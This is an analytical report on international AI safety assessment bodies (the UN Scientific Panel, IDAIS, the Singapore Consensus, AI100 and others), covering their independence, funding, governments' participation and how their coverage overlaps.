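Negotiators disagreed over whether governments should have a channel for guiding the Panel. The outcome mostly favoured the Global North, which had opposed one. No plenary of governments oversees the Panel, and it does not have to accept governments' comments. Governments still influence its membership, because they can nominate candidates and the General Assembly appoints them.

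Tucker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's reports, or whether the Panel set its own agenda. The formal answer to the first question was already in the report's disclaimer, and no evidence has emerged that a government changed the report's text. The Panel chooses the subjects of its briefs, but the Dialogue decides when the annual report is due.

Some members of the Panel have ties to their governments. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from the UN information office UNRIC, reports that Ukraine had "serious reservations" about the Russian expert because of close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Panel's website confirms part of this, listing Andrei Neznamov as a managing director at the bank Sberbank, responsible for "human-centric AI", and as chair of Russia's national commission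 on AI ethics. The Japanese member, Yutaka Matsuo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for Japan's Cabinet Office. Like everyone on the Panel, both serve in a personal capacity. Their posts could create a conflict of loyalties, but they are not evidence that either member has acted on a government's behalf.

### Company employees and donors

Governments agreed much more readily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet four of its members work mainly for American ones, as Oweke points out. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce.

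The Panel has good reason to include some people from AI companies, because much of the knowledge about advanced AI is inside those companies. Four members out of 40 also cannot block a finding. But they may have more influence than their four votes give them, because members chose their own working groups and a few people can shape a chapter before the others see it. The co-chairs have not described any rule requiring members to step aside when the Panel discusses their employer's products.

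Panel members must declare all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. Ressa told the Assembly that they do so continually rather than once, and that the Panel has confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can enter its meetings or see its documents. She said that companies and governments are bound to take an interest in the Panel's work but may not interfere in it.

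Outsiders can't check how well this works. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations by individual members in the report, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. They want the Panel to publish its members' declarations and to set up a standing committee that could exclude a member from a discussion. Disclosure to colleagues may be enough to keep members honest, but it does little to reassure a government that has no close ties to anyone on the Panel.

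Tucker and colleagues make a similar complaint about money. The report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. It does not give the amounts, any conditions, or how much of the support was in kind, though Tucker and colleagues add that these missing details are "not evidence of capture". They propose a common fund that no donor could tie to a particular product. The Panel clearly needs donors' contributions, because Bengio asked governments in his June briefing to keep paying for meetings like the one in Madrid.

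The critics of the Panel's independence declared interests of their own. Dignum belonged to the UN advisory group that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The article also unfairly misquotes the Panel's disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members disagreed with something. The disclaimer actually says that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". The wider criticism still holds, because the Panel has a mandate to document disagreement. It documents disagreement in the research, for instance on jobs and growth, but doesn't report where its own members differed.

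A more serious accusation came on 25 September, four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed companies it has assessed, and named OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That word could cover anything from a hidden payment to a properly declared interest, and the UN requires declarations because it expects members to have some interests. The UN and the Panel's general defence is that members serve as individuals and disclose their interests, and that nobody outside the Panel approves its findings.

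The allegation concerns ties. Showing that a donor influenced a finding would take more evidence, such as a draft that changed after a donor complained or a payment that depended on the result. The September brief is some evidence that the Panel is not simply protecting OpenAI's investors, since a panel with that aim would be unlikely to have begun with a harsh assessment of OpenAI's agents. But the brief does not count against a subtler influence on which subjects the Panel takes up. Until the Panel publishes its members' declarations and the size of each donation, officials can trust its individual findings, which cite studies anyone can check, more than its choice of what to emphasise.

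## Statements and studies by independent groups of scientists

Scientists who meet on their own initiative, without a UN resolution, can choose any subject, recommend policies and publish whenever they are ready. For example, the UN Panel is not allowed to study military AI, but Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) made the use of AI in wars one of the main points of its November 2026 report.

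An independent group of scientists has no right to test models or see companies' data, and no government has promised to read its work. It also chooses its own members, which can reduce its legitimacy in countries that aren't represented.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings of senior scientists, mostly from China and Western countries. Four people founded them in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, runs the meetings with a different partner each time.

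IDAIS had held five meetings by the end of 2026. The first four descriptions below follow the summaries in its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Meeting | What the signatories called for or warned of |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines that AI development should not cross |
| Venice, 2024 | Treating AI safety as a global public good, and preparing for emergencies |
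| Shanghai, July 2025 | The risk of misalignment, meaning AI systems with goals their makers did not intend |
| London, April 2026 | Joint measures against AI cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The London meeting took place at the Royal Society, Britain's science academy. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, described it in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Over three days, the scientists and some governance experts drafted and signed a joint statement. This was much faster than the UN Panel's four months, but the statement is much shorter and does not review the evidence.

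The signatories warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill and no state backing could master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. Anyone can check this warning in April 2027, which makes it more useful than most joint declarations. The British institute's network tests make it more plausible, though they do not show how many criminals could obtain a model without safeguards.

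Many names recur, and the founders are the people the organisers could most easily invite again. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, FAR.AI's page on the participants, lists Yao as a signatory of the first three statements and Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory of the Beijing and Venice statements. A participant who dislikes a sentence can argue for a change at the meeting or decline to sign. Readers see only the names of those who signed, so they can't tell whether the wording was easy to agree on or all that was left after a long argument.

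It is not very clear who pays. The Berggruen Institute was the partner in Venice, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was the partner in London. Either may have contributed staff or a venue rather than money.

It is hard to trace any government decision to one of the statements. The Dialogues are connected to official assessments mainly through people involved in both. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and Yao, Zhang and Russell are among the Safety Report's senior advisers. These links probably help ideas spread, but they also make the three sources less independent of one another.

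### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, is an agenda for technical research on AI safety. A research agenda requires less agreement than a statement about risk, because scientists who disagree about whether people could lose control of AI can still agree that somebody should study the question.

The Singapore Consensus came out of a one-day meeting at the Singapore Conference on AI on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments took part, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a notice from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI). Werner (2025), in *Singapore Consensus Outlines Global Roadmap for AI Safety Research*, counts contributors from 11 countries. The institute praises the participants as "the best global minds", but the phrase doesn't explain how they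 were selected.

The organisers did not start from nothing. The abstract of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the document as building on the Safety Report. The participants discussed which areas of research deserved priority, and the organisers combined the results into one text. It sorts the research into three groups:

- building systems that people can trust in the first place
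- assessing the risks of a system
- monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong

*Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website, explains that the last group includes monitoring the wider AI ecosystem as well as individual systems, and research on how societies could adapt to the changes AI brings.

People who disagree about priorities can still endorse a list like this, because adding a topic is easier than arguing about whether to remove another. That makes the list less useful to a research funder with money for only three projects. It also explains why companies found it easy to take part. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, told Euronews (2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had sent people because they wanted to share their safety concerns. That may well be true, but agreeing that a subject needs more research does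 not oblige a company to delay a product or publish its test results.

Singapore's government ran the conference and publishes the document, so it presumably paid for most of it. The Consensus is therefore less independent of governments than the Dialogues are, but it has a natural route into official work through Singapore's institute, which belongs to the Network and leads some of its joint tests. The article on the OECD's website recommends the agenda to governments as a shared roadmap and a common language, but this doesn't show that any government has changed its research budget. The clearest link to an official assessment is the Safety Report's influence on the Consensus, not the reverse.

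The institute calls the Consensus a "living document" and has since posted Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Revising the list suits a field whose research priorities change every year. Each edition would be more informative if it also showed which problems researchers had solved and which they had given up on.

### Stanford's hundred-year study

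AI100 works much more slowly, recruiting a new panel every five years to assess the state of AI, and it plans to continue for at least a century. The idea came from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had commissioned a study of AI's long-term future in 2008 as president of the main American association for AI research. Stanford accepted the proposal in 2014.

A Standing Committee with rotating membership supervises the AI100 study. According to Microsoft's *AI100 framing memo* (2016), the committee recruits each panel, which works for about a year and then publishes assessments and recommendations. Nobody outside AI100 nominates or elects the panel. The first panel, in 2016, had 17 members, and its organisers admitted that because they had so little time, it was less diverse in geography and discipline than they wanted. Grosz and Stone (2018) write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial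 Intelligence and Its Impact* that some readers had noticed this lack of diversity. For the second report, the committee added more experts in ethics and social science and paid for two preparatory workshops, which it chose from more than 100 proposals.

Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 2026 panel, which had 12 members. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) names Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker among the others. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026) names three more who work in Germany, Lucie Flek, Iryna Gurevych and Iyad Rahwan. Walsh also served on the 2021 panel.

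The panel answers 12 standing questions, which AI100 introduced in 2021 so that later panels could answer them again. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises* lists several of these questions, which cover the most promising opportunities for AI, the most pressing dangers, what governments should do, how AI has affected social and economic relationships, and whether building human ways of thinking into machines works in the long run. The panel for the 2026 report was the first that could compare its answers with earlier ones to the same questions.

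*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the AI100 report's 12 main points. They include the concentration of advanced AI in a few American and Chinese organisations, the risk of cyberattacks, the loss of trust in photographs and recordings, and the public's lack of influence over how companies develop AI. The panel found AI governance fragmented, with little agreement among states on its direction. It also concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way", because the heavy investment does not yet show up in economic statistics or companies' returns. The Safety Report would give a finance ministry little help with that question.

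The last point is that the pace of progress had surprised nearly everyone, and the panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time people read it. The next report will not appear until about 2031, but the AI Index, a separate project that grew out of AI100, partly fills the gap by publishing data every year. The five-yearly reports are better for seeing how expert opinion has changed than for finding out what a model can do now.

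Panel members disagree, but they settle much of their disagreement before publication. In AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the second panel thanked the Standing Committee's chair, Peter Stone, for negotiating "clever solutions" to differences of opinion, which it said were not uncommon. It also thanked the committee for comments on everything from tone to word choice. According to the preface, the report both reconciles different perspectives and sets them side by side. But a reader cannot tell which members lost an argument, whereas the Safety Report's rules at least allow an adviser to record a dissent.

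Eric and Mary Horvitz funded AI100, according to domain-b's *Stanford to host 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2015). Eric Horvitz, who founded the study and worked for a large AI company, also helped supervise it for several years as a member of the Standing Committee, until 2019. The 2021 panel included employees of Google, LinkedIn and Sony AI. However, Horvitz endowed the study at Stanford, so AI100 does not have to ask for new donations before each report. A similar endowment would make both the UN Panel and the Safety Report more secure.

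Among these groups, AI100 has the best evidence that officials used its work, although that evidence comes from the people who ran the study. Grosz and Stone write that the first report helped to shape workshops sponsored by the White House science office, and the reports that followed. Finland's prime minister also invited Stone to speak at the announcement of the country's AI strategy in February 2017. The invitation shows that the government was interested, but it doesn't show that the report changed the strategy. The 2026 report came out on 10 November, so it is too early to know who will use it.

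### The International Science Council and the academies

The International Science Council's members are organisations rather than individuals. They include national academies, research councils and international scientific unions, among them the US National Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology. The Council formed in 2018, when the main international councils for the natural and social sciences merged, and it depends on members' dues and grants. Pouget and colleagues consider it as a possible host for a report on advanced AI, and think it has less geopolitical baggage than the alternatives but weaker funding.

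The Council has a good record of advising the UN, partly inherited from its predecessors. In 1985 its natural-science predecessor, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme held a climate conference in Villach, Austria, whose conclusions helped persuade governments to create the IPCC three years later. The Council now helps organise the scientific community's contributions to UN talks on sustainable development. Its work on AI is more modest. In 2023 it published a framework to help officials evaluate new digital technologies, including large language models. The framework sets out what officials should consider but does not assess how likely or severe each risk is.

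National academies usually elect their members for scientific achievement and appoint a committee for each study, often at a government's request. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required the Defense Department to commission the National Academies to study AI and biological risks. Their committee reported in 2025 that AI tools could help to design toxins and other fairly simple molecules, but could not yet design a new virus. When a government commissions a study, at least one reader in government is interested in it from the start. The National Academies also send drafts to outside reviewers and let committee members publish a dissent. But a government in another region may see such a study as American advice, however good the science is.

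### Whether the agreement means anything

Critics can fairly object that a group which picks its own members can produce agreement by choosing people who already agree. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 AI researchers consider the loss of control an urgent danger. Organisers who invite 30 of those 300 will get a unanimous statement, and other organisers could just as easily get the opposite statement by inviting 30 of the remaining 700. In either case, the signatures show only that at least 30 researchers hold the view, so officials should not read such a statement as a survey of the field.

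Self-selection can also lead a panel to understate risks. Grosz and Stone explain that the first AI100 panel gave little weight to positions it considered "excessively optimistic or pessimistic", because it wanted a balanced and sober report. Grosz and Stone concluded in 2018 that a general-purpose AI capability that could be built into any device "remains science fiction". Eight years later, AI100's third panel wrote that risks once seen as pure science fiction were now emerging. The first panel's moderation had made it look reliable, but some of the views it set aside deserved more attention. A more representative panel might have made the same mistake, since few people in 2016 predicted where AI would be in 2026.

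Defenders of the Dialogues can reply that the point is to get scientists from rival countries to accept the same wording. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the meetings with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. It credits Pugwash, which shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, with influencing several arms treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The comparison is encouraging, but Noema is not a neutral source, because its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting. Governments also had their own reasons to sign those treaties, so it is difficult to say how much the scientists contributed.

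The claim that scientists can talk when governments cannot is also weaker than it was. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in May 2026 to begin a new round of official talks on AI safety. In September, the American side announced that the two governments would also launch a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

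Unofficial meetings are still worth having because official talks can stop after an unrelated dispute, while the Dialogues have met every year since 2023. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman draws on seven years in another unofficial dialogue, on AI and national security, to discuss why such contacts should continue despite the countries' rivalry. Scientists who already know each other can also tell their governments which subjects are likely to be fruitful. Cyberattacks and biological misuse, the subjects of the London statement, are good candidates because both countries would suffer if criminals became capable of either.

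The organisers of the Dialogues could answer part of the criticism by publishing a list of everyone they invited, including those who declined to sign. Readers would then know much more about how the agreement came about. But some scientists might stop coming, because publicly refusing to sign could be as awkward for them at home as signing, and the meetings would have little value without them.

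## Which governments take part, and on what terms

Scientists can sign a statement without asking their governments, but the official bodies need governments to nominate experts, pay for the work or at least read the results. Governments choose which bodies to take part in, and none of the seven governments in this table takes part in all five.

| Government | The Network | OECD's AI work | Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN Panel | World AI Cooperation Organization |
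|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Member | Declined to back it, after backing the 2025 edition | Voted against appointing its members | Not a member |
| China | Not a member | Not a member | Nominated an expert | Supports it | Founder and host |
| European Union | Member | Takes part, but is not one of the 38 members | Nominated an expert | Supports it | Not a member |
| United Kingdom | Member and coordinator | Member | Nominated an expert and provides the secretariat | Supports it, and wants it to publish its procedures | Not a member |
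| India | Not a member | Takes part through the Global Partnership on AI | Nominated an expert | Supports it, but wants it to keep strictly to its mandate | Not confirmed |
| Brazil | Not a member | Takes part through the Global Partnership on AI | Nominated an expert | Supports it, and wants the UN to lead | Founding signatory |
| Kenya | Member | Not a member | Nominated an expert | Supports it, and wants more on practical effects | Not confirmed |

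Governments' rights vary widely between the bodies. An OECD member can hold up a definition it dislikes. A government with a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel can only comment on drafts through that nominee. Governments have no seats on the UN Panel, even when their citizens are members. For example, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado, belong to the Panel although their own government opposes it (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

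The last column has gaps because the official announcements name only some of the countries that signed China's agreement. India and Kenya are not among those named.

### The United States' retreat

The United States has pulled back from international assessments in stages but has not left all of them. The first full Safety Report, in January 2025, named the US Department of Commerce among its backers. President Trump took office that month, so this support reflects the previous administration's position more than his.

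In August 2025 the new US administration let the General Assembly create the UN Panel by consensus. It was willing to vote alone, since at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Its position had hardened by September, when it opposed every multilateral initiative on governing AI at a Security Council debate, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

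The second edition of the Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026 without American support. Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Nobody has explained why, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. American officials may have disliked the content, or they may have been withdrawing from international agreements more generally, as the country had done in January with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

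The refusal probably did little harm to the report's science, because American companies still reviewed the drafts and the writers didn't need any government's consent. It more likely reduced the report's influence in Washington, where an official can now dismiss the report as something the administration chose not to support.

On 12 February, nine days after the report appeared, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the UN Panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel itself and abstained because of the Russian expert, not because it shared the American objection.

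The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, the Associated Press reported.

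The Panel has no power to regulate, so the first objection seems misdirected, but it has some basis. Assessments are often used as a basis for rules, and the Panel's July report said that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. The argument about authoritarian influence is harder to apply to the Panel, because experts from China and Russia hold only three of the 40 seats and no government can change the text. That argument fits the Global Dialogue better, where governments speak for themselves.

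The United States objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which leaves it room to accept a different version later. It did not speak when the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June, but it sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, to the Global Dialogue in July. According to Tanner and colleagues, she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

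Washington is more comfortable in technical groups and in groups it leads. It remains in the Network and the OECD. In June 2026 it also hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. At the summit, 34 other countries joined it in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Pax Silica deals with trade and supply chains, so it can't replace an assessment of risk. The United States also has influence that doesn't depend on membership, because most of the leading closed models are American and the White House can ask companies to withhold them, as British testers found in September.

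### China's several channels

China belongs to neither the Network nor the OECD, but it takes part in both of the large synthesis reports. It nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for the first full Safety Report and again nominated an expert for the second. Two Chinese scientists sit on the UN Panel: Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and Song Haitao, who runs an AI research institute in Shanghai. A commentary from China's Fudan University, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), presents them as strengthening the perspective of the Global South.

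The Chinese government wants the UN to lead on AI. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, China's representative urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computers, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. In June, according to the UN transcript, China warned against an "AI Iron curtain", called on countries to share knowledge and open-source technology, and said it hoped the Panel would give practical recommendations.

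Much of this would suit Chinese companies, which make many of the best open-weight models, though that doesn't make it bad advice for a country that cannot afford to build its own. But a government deciding whether to rely on open models also needs to know their risks. The Fudan commentary accepts this and calls for stronger safeguards on open models, more independent testing and a common channel for reporting incidents. Chinese and Western experts are therefore closer on assessment than their governments' speeches suggest.

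China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in early 2025. It links existing research institutions, whereas the British institute is a single government laboratory. Axios (2025) reported that participants from the association spoke at AI Safety Connect, an event held during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and that no American official spoke there. There is no sign that the association has published an international risk assessment of its own.

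The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, launched the newest testing project at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026. The initiative aims to build a shared system for evaluating foundation models, the large models on which many applications depend. According to Tanner and colleagues, it calls on organisations around the world to pool their testing capabilities and benchmarks.

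This comes closer to assessing risk than anything else China has launched internationally, and it overlaps with the Network's work. So far it is an invitation to cooperate and has produced no joint results that an assessor could use. Its value will depend on what participants decide to measure. For example, a shared benchmark for medical questions would help a hospital choose a model but wouldn't show whether the model could help someone attack the hospital's computers.

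### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest project is a new international organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters.

Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia sent ministers to sign. Eight more countries followed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding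 members, the same number as the OECD.

Signing shows that a government intends to join, and ratification makes the agreement binding on it. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify. Brazil sent its minister for public-sector innovation, Esther Dweck, to the signing but had not ratified by then. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

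The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the international organisation for AI cooperation as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC, a communications organisation for post-Soviet states, lists more specific main functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) also mentions joint research.

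None of these functions is an assessment of risk, and the organisation has not produced one. Joint research could eventually lead to assessments, particularly if the members set up a scientific committee. For now, officials may have reason to go to the organisation for training or affordable technology, but not for evidence about AI risk.

Tanner and colleagues see the organisation as part of an attempt to build an alternative structure for governing AI. China describes it as following the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. Both descriptions may be accurate. The organisation is legally separate from the UN and China will host it, but joining it doesn't require a country to leave any other body.

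Several members clearly do not see membership as choosing a side. Brazil and Indonesia also nominated experts to the Safety Report. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the American summit in late June and signed the Chinese agreement three weeks later. Dealing with both powers is a sensible way for a country that builds few advanced models to get more offers.

### What developing countries asked for

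When Bengio and Ressa briefed the General Assembly in June 2026, Uruguay spoke first, on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries. The group wanted the Panel to fit in with existing UN initiatives without duplicating them. It also asked how the Panel would deal with financing, technology transfer, and intellectual property barriers.

Brazil said that countries must avoid "institutional, political, and technical fragmentation". It called the UN the most legitimate and inclusive forum, and said that technical standards that let systems work together are an economic necessity for developing nations. Without such standards, a health ministry could buy an AI system that cannot exchange data with its hospitals' existing systems, and then have to pay to connect them or replace one. If many international bodies hold separate meetings, a ministry with two people working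 on AI also can't send somebody to all of them.

Less than a month later, Brazil signed the agreement for a new organisation outside the UN. This is hard to reconcile with its speech, because another organisation means more meetings and possibly another set of standards. Brazil could answer that the Shanghai organisation will offer practical help that the Panel cannot. That argument holds only if the two do different work, and the Shanghai organisation's work on standards could easily overlap with that of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that already develops AI standards.

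India's main concern was balance. It told the co-chairs that the Panel should study risks rigorously but not focus only on them, and asked for "equal attention" to the ways developing countries can benefit from AI. The request was fair, because the Panel's mandate covers opportunities as well as risks. But giving the two equal space whatever the evidence shows would be a mistake. The request is better read as asking the Panel to look as hard for evidence of benefits as for evidence of harm, and then report what it finds.

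India also wanted the Panel not to prescribe policy. But the Group of 77, whose statement India had just endorsed, asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China and the Philippines asked for recommendations too. The developing countries therefore agree that they want a larger part in governing AI, but disagree about what a scientific panel should do for them.

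Some developing countries also see AI risk as their own concern. Kenya's delegate called AI "increasingly a social issue" and raised bias, misinformation, privacy and job losses. Kenya also wanted independent oversight of powerful models, and separate attention to fields such as health, farming and finance because their risks differ. Bangladesh asked about workers in garments, freelancing and outsourced office services, who could lose their jobs to automation even if their country builds no AI. Uganda said that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems, and Nepal complained that it inherits systems with no international way to assess them.

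Other countries raised gaps in the evidence. Indonesia noted that research on AI from developing countries remains limited, and asked the Panel to work with more researchers there and add regional case studies. In EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), the EU also asked how the Panel would capture the effects of AI where data are scarce. Choosing a synthesis report's authors more carefully cannot fill these gaps. If nobody has studied how AI affects garment workers in Dhaka, even a Bangladeshi expert on the Panel has no research on the subject to cite.

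Funding also affects which governments feel that an assessment is theirs. The Fudan commentary argues that when rich countries pay for the Panel's work, their support must bring shared ownership as well as an agenda. China is not one of the Panel's donors. An unconditional contribution from China or another large developing country would strengthen the argument.

### Capacity-building or safety first

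The split between these priorities also appeared in preparations for the first Global Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that six months of consultations produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

This doesn't show that governments are indifferent to safety. A ranking doesn't measure how close the first and second choices were, and people who send in submissions are not a random sample of their countries. The UN also has far more developing countries than developed ones. Governments of developing countries have to provide schools and clinics as well as prevent accidents, and a country with little access to AI may reasonably worry more about missing its benefits.

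The two aims overlap when countries are building the capacity to test AI. If Uganda trained a team to evaluate models in local languages, it would gain both skills and protection. The Network's multilingual tests suggest that such work is needed. Britain took roughly this view in June, when it supported capacity-building that gives countries access to scientific expertise, evaluation methods and shared tools, "rather than infrastructure alone".

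The Group of 77 also asked for affordable financing and technology transfer. Data centres and technology cost more to share than testing methods do, and a scientific panel cannot provide the financing or the technology, however good its reports are. Governments that judge the UN Panel by whether it narrows the gap in computing power will be disappointed, because it has no money to spend on computers.

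The Chinese organisation says it will concentrate on practical partnerships and capacity in the Global South, which governments ranked first, while the Safety Report and the Network concentrate on what most other groups ranked first. This difference in focus probably explains some of the Chinese organisation's quick growth better than ideology does. It also gives the countries behind the Safety Report and the Network a reason to offer practical help alongside their assessments, such as training testers or funding local studies.

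Developing countries may soon have fewer chances to press these demands. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in May 2027, whereas the Panel's members serve until February 2029. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, states will have to question the Panel's later findings at the co-chairs' briefings to the General Assembly, where each national delegation has three minutes to speak.

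## Checking where the assessments overlap, disagree or leave gaps

A ministry that can't send somebody to every meeting can still compare what the bodies publish. It will have to do this itself, since nobody is responsible for the assessments as a group. The check has five steps:

1. List the topics the ministry has to decide about, before opening any report. A contents list gives no hint of what the writers left out.
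2. For each topic, mark which bodies cover it and at what depth: a section that weighs the evidence, a short passage, a mention or nothing.
3. Trace the important claims to the original studies, and find out who worked on more than one assessment.
4. Compare the wording. Two statements may differ because they concern different questions, groups of people or dates.
5. Look for rows that are empty or almost empty.

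The two synthesis reports of 2026, the Safety Report and the UN Panel's preliminary report, overlap the most, so they are a good place to try this.

### Who covers what

| Topic | Safety Report | UN Panel | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Section, 7 pages | Box of about 2 pages, plus shorter findings | The Panel has newer results, some from the same tests |
| Biological misuse | Section, 7 pages, with chemical weapons | Mention | The Panel's only reference is to a Safety Report update |
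| Loss of control | Section, 8 pages | Short passages | The two answer different questions |
| Jobs | Section, 5 pages | Section on the economy, about 2 pages | The apparent conflict is mostly about different groups of workers |
| Child safety | Short passage | Several longer passages | The Panel has more evidence, some of it newer |
| Copyright | Nothing | Mention | Almost empty |
| Military use | No section | Excluded by its mandate | Empty |

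Page counts are a crude measure, particularly as the Panel's whole report has only 58 pages, but a biosecurity official can use them to decide which report to open. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which o3, an OpenAI model, did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. They also cite a survey of the best specialised AI tools for biology, which found that 23% had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the tools surveyed was both risky and free to download.

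The same section explains why the evidence is still limited. A researcher who tested directly whether AI helps people make a biological weapon could break national law or an international treaty, so most studies use harmless substitute tasks. The Panel covers biological misuse in one short paragraph in its list of evidence gaps and mentions it briefly in its box on cyberattacks. An official who relied on the Panel would learn that the risk is uncertain, but not much about why.

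For child safety, the official should start with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel took its estimate of 1.2 million child victims of sexual deepfakes from a 2026 UNICEF brief, which appeared after the Safety Report's evidence cut-off. The Panel also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, and it covers AI toys, companion chatbots and children's rights. The Safety Report has a paragraph on sexual images of children in its section on AI-generated content. That paragraph says nobody knows how common it is for children to abuse other children with such images, and one of its sources is a study of 17 American educators.

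### Shared people

Four of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also worked on the 2026 Safety Report. Readers can check this by comparing the Panel's published member list with the Safety Report's author list, which names Bengio and 91 others. The four are Bengio; Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, who were senior advisers to the Safety Report; and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee on Bengio's advisory panel. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the same advisory panel, but he isn't a member of the UN Panel.

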